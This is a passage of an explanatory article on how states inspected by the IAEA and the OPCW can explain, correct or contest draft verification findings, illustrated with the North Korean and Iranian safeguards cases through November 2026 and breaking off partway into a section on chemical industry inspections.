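# The right of inspected states to clarify and contest draft verification findings

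## How an inspection becomes a finding, and when the inspected state can reply

States that give up a class of weapons by treaty often agree to let an international organisation check that they have done so. Its inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they see on the ground, and sometimes the two differ. There are several steps between the first sign of a difference and a formal judgement that the state broke the treaty, and at most of them the state has some chance to reply. It can explain what the inspectors saw, dispute their account, or put its case to the governments that will judge it. The effect of a reply depends on when the state makes it and who must consider it.

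The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks nuclear material. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and bans the making, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Both organisations start from the state's own declarations. According to guidance from DESNZ, the British ministry that applies the Convention in the United Kingdom, the country submits detailed declarations each year on plants that handle certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit a number of sites around the world to check such declarations.

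In each organisation, a permanent staff called the Secretariat gathers facts and writes reports, and a group of member states decides what conclusions to draw from them. At the IAEA, that group is the 35-member Board of Governors. The IAEA's Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from any outside source and requires member states not to try to influence them. At the OPCW, the Executive Council handles compliance from day to day, under a conference of all the member states. Trapp (2019), who advised the Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators and then worked in the OPCW's Technical Secretariat for thirteen years, describes the Secretariat's role in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* as supplying verified facts from which governments draw their own conclusions. He says inspectors must relate their facts to the suspected breach without prejudging the Council's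 decision.

### Five ways to reply

In a hypothetical case, a storeroom's records list forty drums, but an inspector counts thirty-eight. In a nuclear plant the drums might hold uranium, and in a chemical plant they might hold a nerve agent ingredient that also has civilian uses. The count would be the same whether the plant shipped two drums last week and a clerk has yet to record it, or the state sent them to a secret weapons workshop.

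An inspected state might have any of five powers, which affect the finding in different ways, though people tend to speak of them as a single "right to comment."

| Power | What the state does about the drums | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Accepts the count and produces a shipping note for two drums | What the count means |
| Correct a fact | Shows the inspector two drums behind a partition | The count itself |
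| Record disagreement | Attaches a written comment to the report | Nothing in the inspectors' text, but readers see both versions |
| Ask for new wording | Asks the inspectors to write "not seen" in place of "missing" | The text, if the inspectors agree |
| Argue before the deciding body | Puts its case to the governments that will judge | Their judgement, with the report already written |

The first two depend on evidence, and an inspector who is persuaded may drop the matter. A state can record its disagreement without persuading anyone. A request for new wording gives the state the least to rely on, because the people who wrote the disputed text decide whether to change it, unless a treaty takes that decision away from them.

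### From the storeroom to the vote

*IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes how the agency classifies inspectors' findings. A mismatch between a plant's records and an inspector's observations is a discrepancy, and so is an unexplained event on a surveillance camera. If the mismatch involves a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the agency treats it as a possible anomaly and informs its Director General. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A refusal to let inspectors in and a satellite image that suggests an unreported facility also count as anomalies.

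The state has nothing to answer yet, but it can collect the evidence it will need. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* entitles the state's representatives to watch everything the inspectors do, to receive copies of the data they gather about its facilities, and to keep a portion or a duplicate of every sample. Without those rights, a state that believed the inspectors had made a mistake would have little evidence beyond its own word. An escort in the storeroom can also point out the partition during the inspection, when a mistake is easiest to correct.

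The inspectors next ask the state to explain. The Convention gives them the right to request clarification of any ambiguity, and the state's representative must provide it during the inspection. India's National Authority for the CWC says that Indian law gives this task to the officer who escorts the team. If the shipping note settles the matter, it may go no further. If it does not, the inspectors must notify headquarters at once and include both the open question and the state's clarification in their report. The IAEA also lets the state explain first, whether the issue is a discrepancy or an anomaly.

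Before an OPCW team leaves, it gives the state its preliminary findings in writing, and the state's representative countersigns them. The signature shows only that the representative has taken note of the contents. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016), which cover inspections of sites that handle chemicals on the Convention's control lists, reserve a section for pending issues, where the inspectors list unresolved discrepancies and the state's answers. The team leader may also say orally whether the final report will probably class each discrepancy as an "uncertainty" or only as an issue that needs further attention. This is the state's best chance to seek different wording, but it has no right to a change, because the Convention's general inspection rules do not require one at the state's request. At the IAEA, drafting teams of safeguards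 staff, lawyers and policy staff within the Secretariat write the reports that go to the Board under the Director General's name.

The OPCW then sends the final report to the inspected state, annexes any written comments, and passes both to its Director-General within thirty days of the inspection. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General must ask the state for clarification. This gives the state a second chance to explain, to a more senior official who was not at the inspection. If the uncertainties persist, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay.

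The IAEA's rule looks simpler, since inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who transmits the report to the Board. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this sequence clear and automatic "in theory". In practice, officials have more discretion. A 2011 Carnegie Endowment commentary reads the Board's rules of procedure as leaving it largely to the Director General whether to report a matter at all. UNIDIR adds that the Secretariat has sometimes avoided the word "non-compliance" and left that judgement to the Board. Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022), a paper for a Vienna research centre, mentions less serious cases of undeclared nuclear material that the Secretariat resolved to its satisfaction without involving the Board. A good explanation at this stage can therefore keep a matter from reaching the governments on the Board.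 It can help an innocent state more than any other reply, but it also leaves the least record.

In the last stage, governments judge the case. The IAEA Board decides such questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, while the OPCW Council needs two thirds of all its members. The state can argue its case at this stage. The standard safeguards agreement obliges the Board to hear the state's reassurances before reporting the state, and the Convention requires the Council to consult the states concerned. The governors may also have heard technical briefings from the Secretariat. UNIDIR says these briefings are not official statements and need not exist in writing. A state may therefore be answering points it has never seen in writing.

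The Board can respond to a case in several ways. By UNIDIR's count, Directors General had brought it eight cases by 2020. It found Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria in non-compliance and reported them to the United Nations Security Council for action. It reported Romania and Libya for information only, since both had taken corrective measures. It expressed serious concern about South Korea and Egypt but did not report them to the Security Council. Carlson explains that a state can fail to declare material through misunderstanding, poor communication or weak regulation, and he sees all of these in the South Korean and Egyptian cases. A state that broke its reporting rules may therefore still benefit considerably from showing why it did so.

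### Two mistakes that pull against each other

An inspectorate can make a false finding, reporting that a state broke a rule when it did not. It can also miss a real breach, or report one only after the state has got what it wanted from it.

Letting states reply before a finding is issued reduces false findings, but it can also hide or delay real ones, as some invented figures show. Suppose inspectors meet 100 gaps like the one in the storeroom, of which 90 are clerical errors and 10 are thefts by the state for a weapons programme. If they reported every gap at once as a breach, they would wrongly accuse 90 states and miss no thefts. Now suppose each state first has 30 days to answer, and that 85 of the 90 honest states find the shipping note while two of the 10 cheats forge one well enough to pass. False findings fall from 90 to five, but two real breaches go unreported and the other eight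 reach the deciding body a month later than they could have. The delay matters little if the state needs a year to turn two drums into a weapon. If it needs three weeks, it could finish the weapon before the deciding body receives the finding.

A cheating state also learns from the question which gap the inspectors have noticed, and it may be able to bring in two replacement drums within thirty days.

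The penalty depends on how the step works. Inspectors who can seal the storeroom while they wait lose less than inspectors who must go home, and a shipping note that names a destination gives them somewhere else to look. The five powers also differ in how long they can delay the process. A written comment adds almost no delay if the report moves on by a fixed date with or without it. A right to have the text changed could add a long delay if the report had to wait for both sides to agree on the wording. Giving the state a chance to reply can even help to catch a cheat, because a forged note or a refusal to answer is itself evidence. Carlson notes that the negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement saw a state's failure to use its opportunity to reply as an added ground for the Board to act.

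When a finding comes late, the time the inspected state took to reply may explain only part of the delay, because the OPCW Council has also been slow to decide. The Convention lets the Council vote, partly because a suspected breach calls for a prompt decision, but for roughly its first fifteen years the Council worked almost entirely by consensus. Trapp recounts that it postponed or avoided decisions whenever consensus failed. Some observers spoke of a "culture of deferral".

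### Why outsiders see so little of the exchange

It is hard to know how often replies correct real mistakes, because both organisations keep most of the relevant papers confidential. Few governments would admit inspectors to commercial plants and military sites if trade secrets leaked afterwards. An accusation that is soon disproved can also do lasting harm if newspapers have already reported it.

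Each safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns or pass it to any state, apart from specific information that the Board needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors' reports to be kept confidential, and the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the convention's annex on confidential information is as binding on members as its articles. Reports to the IAEA Board can also start out restricted. An IAEA (2026) report on Iran became public when the Board lifted the restriction at its meeting of 10 June 2026. Records of how the rules were negotiated were restricted too. Carlson had to reconstruct the negotiation of the standard safeguards agreement from an American review that stayed classified until the 1990s out of deference to the IAEA's restrictions on Board deliberations.

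The public evidence on the right of reply is skewed. When a state's explanation works, the discrepancy may never reach the deciding body, and the public hears nothing. When it fails, the case may end up before the Security Council. The well-known cases are therefore mostly ones in which the state's explanations did not satisfy the inspectors, and anyone who judged the right of reply by them alone would conclude that it seldom corrects anything. Other cases are harder to identify because of how they were labelled. Trapp reports that the OPCW treated many lapses as "implementation deficiencies" to avoid the political consequences of calling them non-compliance. Even the number of formal findings at the IAEA is disputed: UNIDIR counts four, while Carlson counts six by including Romania and Libya.

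Comparing an OPCW team's preliminary findings with the final report on the same inspection would directly show what changed after the inspected state replied. The OPCW's templates provide for two printed copies of the preliminary findings and one of the final report.

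## How explanations fared in North Korea and Iran

The standard safeguards agreement obliges the IAEA's Board to hear a state's reassurances before reporting it. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access, lets a state explain an inconsistency before the agency draws a conclusion from it. Neither rule sets a number of days for the state to answer. One exchange between North Korea and the agency lasted eleven months, and another between Iran and the agency lasted about six years.

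### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. On 4 May the government gave the IAEA its first inventory, which listed about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity. North Korean officials said technicians at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, had extracted all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors arrived the same month. Over several visits they wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from extracting it.

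A laboratory can work out when plutonium was extracted. One type of plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium, and extraction removes whatever americium has built up, so the amount that has since grown back shows how long ago the extraction took place. The specks from Yongbyon dated from 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste and the declared plutonium also contained different mixtures of plutonium types, which meant they had not come from the same fuel. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared, but it could not tell whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

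North Korea had named one date and one quantity, so chemists could test its account, and their measurements contradicted it. In months of further talks, North Korea gave no explanation that fitted the measurements. The agency then turned to the plant's waste, because its volume and make-up would show how much fuel the plant had processed. American satellite photographs showed two places nearby that looked like waste stores, which North Korea seemed to have disguised during 1992. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites, a visit beyond the routine ones that the agency hardly ever requests.

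North Korea refused. It said that the two sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the agency was acting on intelligence from a hostile country. The first objection was weak, because a safeguards agreement does not exempt a site just because it is military. The second was fair about the photographs, but the agency had already found the mismatch through its own samples. The Board looked at the photographs in a closed session. On 25 February it declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, by 28 votes to 2 with four abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council.

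North Korea's explanations did nothing to narrow the suspicion, and the agency never saw inside the two suspected stores. The explanations took up time, but this seems to have made little difference, because inspectors kept visiting Yongbyon throughout, the disputed plutonium already existed, and only seven weeks passed between Blix's request and the Board's finding. The more damaging delay came in the spring of 1994. While governments were still negotiating, operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that would have revealed its history. Those rods held enough plutonium for several weapons. North Korea said it had finished extracting it in 2003, after expelling the inspectors, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

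### Iran's imported centrifuge parts, 2003 to 2005

In 2003 the IAEA began inspecting a plant that Iran was building at Natanz to enrich uranium. The plant's centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, would raise the share of uranium-235, the type that fuels reactors and bombs. Iran had described its programme as home-grown and said that it had not yet tested any centrifuges with uranium. But cloths wiped over equipment at Natanz picked up particles of highly enriched uranium, of a kind that Iran had never declared. This raised the obvious suspicion that Iran had made the material in secret.

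Iran answered in August 2003 that it had bought centrifuge parts abroad through middlemen, and that the parts had arrived already contaminated. To give this explanation, Iran had to abandon its earlier claim that its programme was home-grown. Its conduct at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, also made the explanation harder to believe. Iran had refused to let inspectors take samples there in the spring, and when it allowed them to in August, they found that the building had been extensively renovated. Their samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop.

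The agency needed comparison samples to accept or reject Iran's claim that the uranium particles came from contaminated imported parts. Early results cast doubt on this. By February 2004 the agency had found mostly low-enriched uranium on parts made in Iran, but both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium on imported parts. It could not see why the two would differ if the imported parts had contaminated the others. The imported parts had originally come from Pakistan through a smuggling network, and in May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the agency's laboratory near Vienna for comparison. That September the agency reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from. It could not determine the origin of all the particles, and the source of the low-enriched ones remained in doubt.

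Iran's explanation, which had looked like an excuse, turned out to be largely true. If the Board had treated the particles in 2003 as proof that Iran was making highly enriched uranium, it would probably have made a false finding. The correction took two years, much of it spent getting another country to hand over parts for testing.

The delay did less harm than it might have, because Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment during most of the period and inspectors could check that it had. The successful explanation did not clear Iran of everything else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the Board adopted its resolution on Iran on 24 September 2005, three weeks after the agency's report on the particles. The governors found non-compliance because of what Iran had concealed, including the secret tests and undeclared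 imports, and reported the case to the Security Council the following February.

### Four places that Iran had not declared

The next dispute began in September 2018, when Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store. The IAEA saw on commercial satellite images that crews began scraping and landscaping the ground there in early November. Its inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. An analysis on Iran Watch, *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*, concluded that Iran had most likely spread earth and rubble over the places where containers had stood. If Iran removed evidence in those months, it did so before the agency had put formal questions to it.

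Those questions followed in 2019 and came to cover Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian as well. Inspectors sampled the first two in 2020 and found uranium particles, as they had at Turquzabad. The agency judged that another visit to Lavisan-Shian would be pointless because Iran had levelled the site in 2003 and 2004. By early 2021, according to Dawn's *IAEA deeply concerned over Iran's undeclared n-site*, the agency was complaining that Iran had not credibly explained the Turquzabad particles after 18 months.

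The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran follow the case in detail. The February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, gives the agency's view of each of the four places. Iran answered on all four in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which it sent to the agency on 3 June 2025.

| Place | What the IAEA thinks happened | How Iran explains it | Where the agency left the matter |
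|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Workers drilled a disc of uranium metal and treated the flakes with chemicals, at least twice | The agency closed the matter in 2004, and the city cleared the land for an expressway | Stopped pursuing it in January 2022 |
| Marivan | Iran ran explosive tests to prepare for using neutron detectors | Crews were destroying old munitions at a disused mine | Stopped pursuing it in 2023 |
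| Varamin | A pilot plant processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | The plant extracted sodium sulphate; saboteurs may have planted the particles | Still open |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored uranium or heavily contaminated equipment there and took some containers away intact in 2018 | The site held scrap and ordinary goods, and workers cut up every container on the spot; saboteurs planted the particles | Still open |

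In two of the four rows, the agency stopped pursuing the matter, for different reasons. Between March and June 2023, Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles of depleted uranium (the uranium left over after enrichment) at Marivan, so the agency stopped treating Marivan as outstanding. It did not withdraw its view that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work there. After Iran's reply, the physical evidence was no longer in dispute, but an inference about the explosive tests remained.

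Iran had not persuaded the IAEA of anything about Lavisan-Shian. In January 2022 the agency gave up trying to resolve the issue because Iran was supplying too little information, the ground had changed and too many years had passed. It told Iran that the issue was "no longer outstanding at this stage", the same status it later gave Marivan. Iran has since treated both cases as settled in its favour. That reading is understandable for Marivan, at least about the particles. For Lavisan-Shian, it treats the agency's failure to find out what happened as an acquittal, which the wording of the agency's own reports made easy to do.

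The exchange over the two remaining places made little progress. In November 2022 the Board asked Iran for four things, which the IAEA (2024) restated two years later: technically credible explanations for the particles, the present whereabouts of the uranium or contaminated equipment, whatever documents and answers the agency needed, and access to places and material, including to take samples. Iran wrote in June 2023 that it had exhausted its efforts to discover where the particles came from. In August 2023 it said that workers had dismantled every container at Turquzabad, and it promised to show where the pieces had gone, but it had not done so by February 2025.

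### A correction that opened another gap

One dispute from the same years ended when Iran corrected its accounts. In March 2022 the IAEA checked uranium that Iran had brought from a laboratory in Tehran and was dissolving at a conversion plant in Isfahan. Iran had declared 302.7 kilograms, but the agency verified a different amount. Iran supplied corrected accounts in February 2024, and the agency accepted them for the conversion plant.

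The corrected accounts meant, however, that the waste from the laboratory had contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. If so, some uranium from metal-making experiments at the laboratory between 1995 and 2000 was missing. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement error could not explain the gap, and in August and September it said the gap was larger than it had first thought. In October Iran replied that the agency's calculation was wrong and that the accounts for the conversion plant must be revised after all, but the agency refused to reopen them.

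The imbalance could have arisen because a clerk in 2003 overestimated the uranium in barrels of solid waste, which is hard to measure, or because the state hid uranium metal and used the waste figure to cover for it. Iran maintains that there was no imbalance, because the laboratory's material had been under the agency's seals since 2003. But seals applied in 2003 cannot show what happened to the uranium in the 1990s. The correction helped explain the figures at one plant, and it also raised a more specific question about another.

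### Iran's answer to the May 2025 assessment

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, by then Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's past and present safeguards issues. He delivered it on 31 May 2025. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that three of the places, and possibly others, were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has long been critical of Iran, identifies the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin. It says Iran kept leftover material or equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The IAEA also found that Iran had still not given technically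 credible explanations for Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad.

Iran replied three days later with what it called an explanatory note. Iran regularly answers the Director General's reports this way, and the agency circulates the notes to all member states at Iran's request but does not change its own text in response. Iran uses these notes to record disagreement and argue before the deciding body, and it mixes in new explanations. This one ran to 18 pages, and some of its objections are much better than others.

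The Permanent Mission of Iran wrote that the agency had never put several of its conclusions to Iran, and called this "both unprofessional and unfair". These conclusions included the overall claim of a structured programme, the production of explosively driven neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian, the presence of cylinders for uranium gas at Varamin, and a match between particles from Turquzabad and the Tehran laboratory. The objection has some support. The Institute for Science and International Security wrote that the agency was revealing for the first time that it considered the four sites and the missing uranium directly connected. The connection was therefore new to the public, but Iran might have heard it privately.

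Not everything on Iran's list was new, however. Iran complained that the IAEA had suddenly raised the issue of a uranium metal disc at Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA says it gave Iran its assessment of that work in January 2022, and it described the disc in its February 2025 report, which the Board made public that March. Iran and the IAEA contradict each other about whether Iran had received the information on the matching particles, and their letters are confidential.

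The complaint matters because the agency counts unanswered questions against a state, and it should not count questions that nobody asked. Iran had twelve days between the assessment and the Board's vote to respond to anything new in it, which is very little time to answer a claim about a whole programme twenty years earlier. By contrast, it had had about six years to explain the particles at Turquzabad and nearly five to explain those at Varamin.

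**Evidence from Israel.** Iran argued that the assessment depended on documents and photographs from Israel, which has assassinated Iranian scientists and attacked Iranian sites, and that the agency could not show them to be genuine. Iran had good reason to want the evidence tested, since Israel had an interest in the outcome. Outsiders have not seen most of the material. The objection is strongest for Marivan, where Iran had offered a possible source for the particles and the case relied on photographs of what the agency took to be neutron detectors. It is weakest for Turquzabad and Varamin, where the agency's own inspectors collected the particles. Forged documents could have led the inspectors to a site but would not explain the uranium they found there, so Iran needed another explanation.

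Iran said saboteurs had contaminated both places. On 28 May 2025, three days before the assessment came out, Iranian officials showed the agency's head of safeguards what they described as substantive traces of sabotage. The agency mentioned the claim in its report. The claim is not absurd, since Iran's enemies have often sabotaged its nuclear programme and a saboteur with access to the site could scatter uranium dust. But Iran made sabotage its main explanation only after years of other answers, and it offered supporting documents "in due course". It also did not explain why the warehouse's occupants had scraped the ground, beyond saying that the tenant had made minor alterations at the landlord's request before handing the property back. The agency could have checked the claim quickly if it had come with documents, names and dates, but without them it could only wait.

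Iran pointed out that the Board had formally closed its consideration of past nuclear work in December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal with world powers. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls the argument unconvincing. The agency had linked the four places to the weapons work it assessed in 2015, but it was investigating a separate question, undeclared uranium. It also found the uranium particles in 2019 and 2020, more than three years after the Board closed the earlier file. The 2015 assessment had not cleared Iran either. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* recounts that the agency concluded then that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

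Iran also complained that the assessment covered four places when only two remained unresolved. The Board had asked for an assessment of "past and present outstanding issues", so Grossi had stayed within its request.

Some of Iran's objections to the physical evidence were reasonable. It objected that the IAEA had used a single poor-quality satellite image to argue that containers went from Varamin to Turquzabad, and that a failure to find traces of sodium sulphate twenty years later did not prove that nobody had extracted it. The absence of a chemical after demolition is weak evidence. However, the IAEA had cited particle analysis as well as imagery for the movement of containers, and it admitted that Varamin could not account for all the kinds of uranium at Turquzabad. Iran also said it had shown the IAEA film of workers dismantling a container faster than the agency thought possible. If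 the film is genuine, it shows that they could have cut up all the containers in the time available, but not that they did.

Iran and the agency also disagreed about the rules. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to give the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran called the code voluntary and said it had suspended it after the United States abandoned the 2015 deal. The agency replied that Iran had accepted the code in 2003 and could not drop it alone. Iran also noted that no rule forbids enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency agreed but said that the enrichment was a serious concern.

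Grossi had found no credible indications of an undeclared structured programme under way in 2025, and Iran quoted him with approval. The dispute over the four places concerned work that the agency dated mostly to before 2004. Because Iran gave unsatisfactory answers for six years, the agency lost physical evidence and was unsure where some old uranium had gone, but nobody had shown that Iran was using that time to build a weapon at those places.

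### The June 2025 finding

On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance because of its many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material at undeclared places. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council at that meeting.

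Iran's breach was therefore the way it had answered the agency's questions. The Board did not have to decide whether the programme of the early 2000s had been exactly as the agency described. This protected the finding from Iran's best objections, since the unanswered questions about Turquzabad and Varamin were old. It also created an awkward incentive to give false explanations, because a state that offers a plausible but untrue account may fare better than an innocent state that truthfully says it does not know.

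On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. The visit never took place, because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next morning.

### Lost access and slow answers since then

Israel's attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The agency stopped its inspections at once and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. This initial loss of access was unrelated to Iran's right to reply, but the causes became more mixed over the following seventeen months.

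| Period | Why inspections stopped or shrank | What inspectors reached |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | The attacks; the agency withdrew its staff; from 2 July an Iranian law suspended cooperation | Nothing until a visit to the Bushehr power plant on 27 August |
| September 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Iran gave or withheld permission site by site | 12 of 13 undamaged facilities at least once; none of the other nine |
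| 28 February to the end of May 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped work | Nothing |
| June to mid-November 2026 | Iran opened only one site | Bushehr, in June and September |

On 9 September 2025 in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspectors to return to all sites. Iran promised a report on the damaged facilities and the uranium in them. The agency then gave notice of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and of seven more inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan. Iran at first opened only one facility, a research reactor in Tehran. It opened more after a letter of complaint in October. The IAEA wrote in its report of 12 November that Iran now made all cooperation conditional on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council.

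In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador, presented Iran's side to the Board on 20 November. He said the agency itself had suspended its work and withdrawn its staff because of the attacks. He argued that no country had ever bombed safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material in this way, so there was no precedent for inspecting them. The damaged buildings were probably contaminated inside and the attackers were openly threatening to return, so he considered it unsafe to send in even Iranian technicians.

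Much of this is right, and the agency also called the situation unprecedented. But Najafi wrongly told the governors that Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility. By the agency's later count, at least two were still closed to them that day, one of them an early construction site with no nuclear material. The Board still passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the same day that the Cairo agreement was over.

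The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) summarises the letters that followed, which are the clearest record of how the two sides argued.

- On 29 January 2026 the agency asked for access to two undamaged places and for reports on the damaged ones. Without them, it wrote, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material.
- On 2 February Iran answered that it was considering the two visits. It called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks, and said that an end to the threats would make further cooperation possible.
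- On 3 February Grossi replied that Iran could not make its obligations depend on the removal of threats. He added that Iran had never taken up his offer to discuss how inspectors might enter the damaged sites.
- On 6 February the agency asked to see the new Isfahan enrichment plant. It also asked to inspect tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, because satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Iran replied the same day that both places had come under attack and that nobody could expect normal inspections there.
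- On 18 February the agency offered to examine the plant's design papers elsewhere, for instance at an office in Tehran.

The exchange led to inspectors entering the two undamaged places on 14 and 15 February. On the damaged sites, it produced one new claim, that the Isfahan plant had also come under attack. The agency could not check this because Iran had never told it exactly where the plant was.

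The offer of 18 February helps to separate the two causes of delay. Rubble, contamination and the risk of another raid were good reasons for keeping people out of a tunnel, but poor reasons for refusing to bring building plans to a meeting in the capital. The delay in providing the plans, at least, was Iran's choice. A full report on the uranium is a harder case, because someone might have to enter a damaged building to write it, and a precise account of the uranium's location would help anyone planning another strike. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, ten days after the agency's letter, so Iran had been right about the threat, whether or not the legal argument it based on that threat was sound.

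Iran wrote none of these letters in reply to a draft finding. The Board had already ruled, and Iran was explaining why inspectors could not come. The inspectors therefore had nothing to check its answers against. The reports of February and June 2026 both record that Iran had not engaged with the agency at all on the older questions about the undeclared places.

The Board also chose to wait. The agency's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, and in 1993 it found North Korea non-compliant and reported it in the same decision. It took a little over four months to report Iran after its 2005 finding, and fifteen months this time. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in September 2026 that the Board had held back to give Iran further opportunities to comply,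 and that the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites. The Board then referred the case, and Grossi went to the Security Council in October to ask for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

No procedure for commenting on findings required that fifteen-month wait, and bombing made inspection impossible for part of it. The delay is still far more serious than the six years spent on the four old places, because the material is close to weapons grade. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency counts as a significant quantity in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity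 of such material within a month. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* said the stockpile had probably survived the strikes of June 2025.

Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 took a softer line on how inspections might resume. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* recounted that he encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return gradually, while repeating that he could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. He was describing the limits of what the agency could see, and Iran continues to deny that it wants a bomb. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported from the same document that the agency was increasingly worried about the Isfahan plant, which no inspector had yet visited. Murphy's *West presses Iran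 at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" when the Board met on 19 November. By then the agency had not checked the stockpile for seventeen months.

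## Chemical industry inspections: the debriefing, the report and the state's comments

When the OPCW inspects a chemical plant, the rules set most of the deadlines, whereas no rule set a date for Iran's answers to the IAEA, which is partly why that dispute could last six years. Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, inspectors must review their preliminary findings with the state within one day of the inspection, write the final report within ten days, and submit it to the Director-General within thirty days, with any comments from the state attached. Challenge inspections follow separate rules, which also let the state see a draft of the final report.

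Inspectors made 200 visits of this kind in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use except as weapons, Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Eleven of the visits were to Schedule 1 facilities, 42 to Schedule 2 plants and 10 to Schedule 3 plants. The other 137 were to plants that make organic chemicals on none of the lists. The OPCW inspects these plants because a weapons maker could use the same equipment.

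At a plant that handles listed chemicals, the inspectors add what the plant made or bought to its opening stock, subtract what it used, sold, lost or threw away, and compare the result with what is in storage. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, they do this for one to three years of records, or sometimes more. Suppose the storeroom with the two missing drums belongs to a Schedule 2 plant. The plant began the year with 10 tonnes, made 100, used 70 and sold 32, so it should have 8 tonnes, or forty 200-kilogram drums. The inspectors find thirty-eight. The missing 400 kilograms are 0.4% of the year's production, and a slightly inaccurate flow meter could account for them.

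### Evidence the state collects during the visit

Each member state has a National Authority that deals with the OPCW. Its officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. In Britain the escort usually consists of two officials from DESNZ and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. If the state later disputes the count, it has witnesses who know which rooms the inspectors entered.

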